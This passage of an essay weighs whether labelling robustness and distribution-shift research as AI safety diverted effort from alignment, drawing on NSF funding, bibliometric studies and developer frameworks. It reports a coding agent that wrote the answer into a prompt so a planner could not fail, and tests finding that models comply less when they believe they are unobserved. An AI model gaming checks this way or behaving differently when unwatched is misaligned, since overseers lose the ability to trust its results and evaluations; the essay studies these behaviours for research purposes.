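Public funding followed in 2023 with *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a call for proposals from the U.S. National Science Foundation in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It planned to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 projects, with up to $1.5 million for each. Much of the call resembles the 2021 agenda, including the requests for systems that withstand extreme events and monitoring that catches anomalies. The call's examples of silent failure are unjustified confidence on out-of-distribution inputs and "competently achieving unintended objectives", so it covers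 both OOD detection and goal misgeneralization.

The call is also more demanding than the image benchmarks were. It warns that testing on a fixed set of inputs gives only limited assurance in unprecedented conditions, and this applies to ImageNet-C as much as to an ordinary test set. It excludes proposals that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better accuracy on standard tasks, so applicants had to promise something close to differential safety progress. However, it excludes research on securing systems against adversaries, the robustness problem that scaling seems least likely to solve.

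NSF then announced $10.9 million for 11 projects. Two deal directly with unfamiliar conditions. A team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison is designing algorithms that detect data outside the usual distribution, and one from Virginia Tech and Berkeley is studying power systems under distribution shift. Two others, led by Harvard and UCLA, aim to give assurances about how generative AI systems behave. Most of the remaining seven concern the safe control of robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems. No new set of corrupted images appears in NSF's summaries.

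Open Philanthropy gave the program $5 million from its budget for potential risks from advanced AI. If that was all the private money and NSF spent what it planned, three quarters of the total was public money for work on problems the safety community had helped define. This is good evidence that the framing brought in new resources. But the $5 million could have gone to alignment research, and much of the first round went to control engineering. Whether alignment lost anything depends on what else Open Philanthropy would have done with the money and whether enough qualified people were available to do alignment research with it.

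Mainstream recognition of this research is harder to credit to the safety label. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards* (Agarwal, Oh and colleagues, 2022) lists a theoretical paper, *Is Out-of-distribution Detection Learnable?*, among the conference's outstanding papers. Out-of-distribution detection was a research topic before it was labeled safety, so the paper might have won without the label.

### How much safety research is about robustness?

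The answer depends on how a study defines AI safety. *AI safety* (2020), a bibliometric study that collected its data in January 2020, searched for robustness and distributional shift alongside value alignment, reward hacking, fairness and AI policy. So the broad definition was in use before *Unsolved Problems* appeared in 2021. Three later studies set different boundaries for the field.

| Study | Papers | What counts as safety | Main finding |
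|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383, found by November 2023 | Papers that match "safe", "robust" or "align" and state a need for safe AI | Noise and outliers is the largest of eight risk groups |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 on safety or ethics, 2020–2025 | A broad agenda that includes distribution shift | 2,874 papers match only safety keywords |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 on all subjects, 2020–2025 | Alignment, interpretability and security of highly capable systems | Safety rose from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025 |

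Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh show most clearly where the image benchmarks fit in the broad field. For each risk group, they name two influential papers, chosen by citation count. For noise and outliers, these are the ImageNet-C paper and the 2016 paper that proposed the maximum softmax baseline, both led by Hendrycks. The smallest group, undesirable behavior, covers agents that tamper with their own reward or resist correction, and includes the papers that discuss existential risk directly.

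Their search makes this result more likely. A paper on classifiers that tolerate noisy data probably has "robust" in its title or abstract, while one on agents that resist shutdown may contain none of the three search words. They also searched databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, which they concede leaves out forums such as the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the alignment discussion takes place. Mikulik's note on two kinds of robustness, for example, appeared there and not in a journal.

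Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a narrower definition of safety and assigned the robustness of image classifiers to a separate class, reliability. They wanted to keep general reliability gains from counting as safety, citing the 2024 safetywashing study. They checked their labels against those of Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro's method put only 27% in safety, with 31% in reliability, 32% in general machine learning and 10% in ethics. Reliability here also includes uncertainty estimates and explanations of a model's decisions, so the share that concerns shifted images must be smaller than 31%.

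### Was alignment work displaced?

The claim that the safety framing diverted the field combines two criticisms. Ren and colleagues argue that researchers applied the safety label to progress that larger models would have brought anyway. Mikulik argued that a single robustness score can't distinguish a model that has lost ability from one that is pursuing the wrong goal. Together, these criticisms suggest that the benchmarks gave researchers something easy to measure and publish, while goals and deception went unmeasured.

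Silva and Oduro's figures seem to support this. Of the 2,182 safety papers they counted, only 14 are mainly about scheming and deception, and another 14 are about controlling AI systems, testing them for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Together these make up 1.3% of the total. But the count excludes image robustness, so image robustness can't be the reason their share is so small. The largest subjects are interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a model misbehave (422), and alignment training (398). Interpretability may eventually help detect deception, and alignment training is at least an attempt to shape what models do.

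Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how idealized agents reason and pursue goals, was outnumbered rather than displaced. It went from about 6 papers in 2020 to about 8 in 2025, while its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The rest of the field grew mostly after 2022, as researchers turned to language models. Safety papers of all kinds rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, several years after the main image benchmarks appeared.

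Silva and Oduro's counts also leave out workshop papers, preprints and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where we would expect to find many tests of deception and dangerous capabilities. A language model labeled the papers from their titles and abstracts, and a second model agreed with it on the general subject area 85% of the time. That agreement is high enough for comparing 761 papers with 14, but not for interpreting a rise from 6 to 8.

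Measurable problems dominate the field. About 94% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics, and about 1% study people. These figures don't establish that the robustness benchmarks caused this pattern, since machine learning researchers have long favored tasks with numerical scores.

Roytburg and Miller describe an opposite charge of diversion, the "Distraction Argument", which holds that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes talent and money from work on the harms that AI already causes, especially to marginalized groups. Silva and Oduro make a version of this argument about harm to Black communities, which none of the 2,182 safety papers they examined names. On this view, work on ordinary failures corrected a field too concerned with the distant future. Ethics research grew from 318 papers to 1,213 between 2020 and 2025, but its share of papers at the machine learning and language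 conferences fell to 4.2%, while safety's reached 6.4%.

The broad definition of safety seems to have done more to bring machine learning researchers under the safety label than to connect them with people who study AI's effects on society. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of the co-authorship links in their network joined people from the same side of the divide between safety and ethics, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two sides.

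### What developers treat as safety today

The largest AI developers now publish frameworks that set out which capabilities would require extra safeguards. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks converge on three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control. A few cover other harms too, such as NVIDIA's, which includes unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which includes harm in ordinary use. Accuracy on corrupted images is not one of the three shared concerns.

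The frameworks don't list every test developers run, and safety reports for new models can include others. But the frameworks influence which evaluations people build, and independent benchmarks have a similar gap. Yu and colleagues write that well-documented problems such as distribution shift rarely carry over from robustness research into safety evaluation.

This counts against the stronger claims on both sides. If the image benchmarks had taken over the safety field, we would expect more of them among the tests people now use to judge whether a model is safe. And if the broad framing was meant to make robustness a lasting part of safety evaluation, it has had little success so far, though its institutional effects may have lasted longer than its choice of tests.

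### Is distribution shift part of alignment?

A third view is that robustness and alignment were never separate subjects, because misaligned behavior in use is often a failure under distribution shift. Developers presumably wouldn't release a system that behaved badly throughout its training, so if it behaves badly afterwards, its situation has probably changed. Goal misgeneralization is by definition a failure of this kind. Deception is too, if a system behaves well while people are watching during training and differently when they aren't, because the absence of observation is then a distribution shift.

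*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) is the most systematic attempt to connect the two fields, but it supports this view less than its title suggests. Liu, Tang and colleagues match several causes of distribution shift with four areas of safety: security, fairness, trustworthiness and "democracy", meaning wider access to AI research. Sometimes a method for one kind of shift also serves a safety goal. In other cases, they argue, the two problems have the same mathematical form, so researchers can use methods for one on the other.

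Their example for democracy shows how such a match works. In data pruning, engineers discard most of a training set to save computing power, and the model trained on the remainder has to do well on the full distribution. Let *p* be the full distribution, and let *S*(*x*) be 1 if they keep the input *x* and 0 if they don't. The inputs they keep then follow the distribution

$$q(x)=\frac{S(x)\,p(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{p}[S]}$$

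where the denominator is the share of inputs that they keep. This differs from *p*, so pruning creates a covariate shift on purpose, and methods that reweight training examples may help with both pruning and ordinary shifts. The mathematical link is real. The link to safety is that cheaper training lets more people examine advanced models, which is plausible but a long way from ensuring that a system has the right goal. Liu and colleagues note that earlier work has connected distribution shift with alignment, but neither goals nor deception is among their four areas.

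The general argument also has limits, since distribution shift doesn't explain every failure in deployment. Developers may see a problem in training and not fix it, or several systems that are safe on their own may cause harm together. And if every difference between training and deployment counts as a shift, the term is too broad to help identify a remedy.

A more serious difficulty is that shifts can leave the right behavior undetermined. A system too clumsy to lie convincingly has to be honest to avoid being caught in a lie. Once it becomes good at lying, it can avoid being caught without being honest, and the earlier examples don't show which of the two its designers wanted. Research on image corruptions could assume the correct answer was known, because a dog in fog is still a dog, but alignment research has to find a way to specify it.

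Better detectors would not fully solve the problem either, because a system that behaves well only under supervision already detects the shift, and the concern is how it then behaves. For cooperative systems, one proposal is to train them to recognize unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or do something harmless, much as Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016. Researchers who tried this on CoinRun found that sophisticated OOD detectors were bad at noticing that the coin had moved. A crude rule, asking for help after a long time on a level without finishing it, worked better. Levels with a moved coin look almost the same as the training levels, so they give a detector of unusual inputs little to detect.

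Some newer tests of deception resemble a distribution shift benchmark in that they keep the task fixed and change one condition. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of its July meeting, describes a test presented by Lu Wang of the University of Michigan. The test sets a model's own values against a developer's instruction and compares how often the model complies when it believes it is being monitored and when it believes it is not. The gap was wide across models and grew as the stated chance of being watched rose. Changyi Li of Fudan University reported that models that looked safe under normal conditions failed when the tests added pressure, and that stronger models sometimes failed worse.

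These tests measure what Mikulik thought the usual robustness score left out. A model that complies under observation has shown that it can comply, so if it complies less when unobserved, that is evidence about its aims rather than its abilities.

### Reliability in AI agents

The older concern with ordinary failures has also returned, this time for AI agents. At the Seoul meeting, Stephan Rabanser of Princeton argued that engineers in aviation and nuclear power never certify a system on a single accuracy figure. He proposed measuring agents' consistency, robustness, predictability and operational safety. On his benchmarks, accuracy has risen steadily over recent model generations, while reliability has barely changed. Agents now cope with faulty tools, but rewording a request can still make them fail.

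If this finding holds up, agent reliability deserves the safety label more than accuracy on ImageNet-A, which improved almost in step with general capability. But FAR.AI's account gives no figures, and the rank correlation between reliability and capability would still be high if more capable models were consistently more reliable, even by small amounts. The evidence therefore shows that scaling isn't solving the problem quickly, but doesn't establish that reliability is independent of capability.

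Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said that unreliability is one of the main barriers to real-world use. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to fix it, which is the usual objection to calling such work safety research. Gleave said they haven't fixed it partly because developers can improve capabilities with more computing power and data but have no comparable recipe for reliability. Reliability is also hard to measure because serious failures are rare. For example, a tester would need about 30,000 consecutive tasks without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than one in 10,000. Gleave said that there are benchmarks for how well a model writes code but none for how often it will delete a company's live database.

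Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT described a failure that is harder to classify. He asked a coding agent to improve the prompt for a toy planning problem, and the agent wrote the answer into the prompt so the planner couldn't get it wrong. The agent did the wrong thing even though it was perfectly reliable by the measure it had. Hadfield-Menell blamed training on goals that a program can score automatically. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would have recorded a success, so reliability tests for agents need some check on what the agent was trying to do.

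### What a real answer would need

The number of alignment papers and their share of the field cannot show whether the safety framing helped alignment, because that depends on how many people would have worked on alignment without it. Suppose a field has 20 researchers, all working on alignment. The broad framing attracts 100 people to robustness, five of whom later move to alignment, while three of the original 20 switch to benchmark work because it is easier to publish. Alignment's share of researchers falls from 100% to 18%, which looks like diversion, but its number of researchers rises from 20 to 22, which looks like growth. Alignment has eight fewer researchers than it would have had if ten people would have joined without the framing, and two more if nobody would have.

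It is unclear what the same people and funds would otherwise have done, and the careers of a few prominent researchers can't settle the question. Hendrycks went from ImageNet-C to tests of harmful behavior and to the study that criticized his own benchmarks, so robustness work clearly didn't keep him from other safety problems. But he described his work as relevant to safety from early on, so his path is weak evidence about a vision researcher who used ImageNet-C because reviewers expected it.

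A better comparison would follow two groups of vision researchers who started at about the same time, one working on robustness benchmarks and the other on unrelated topics, and count how many in each group later worked on goals, deception or oversight. To study the effect of funding, one could compare teams that narrowly won an NSF grant with those that narrowly missed one, and ask Open Philanthropy which proposals its $5 million would otherwise have funded. These comparisons would still miss the effect that Hendrycks and Mazeika care about most, making safety a normal subject in machine learning, because any such change would also have influenced the researchers in the comparison groups.
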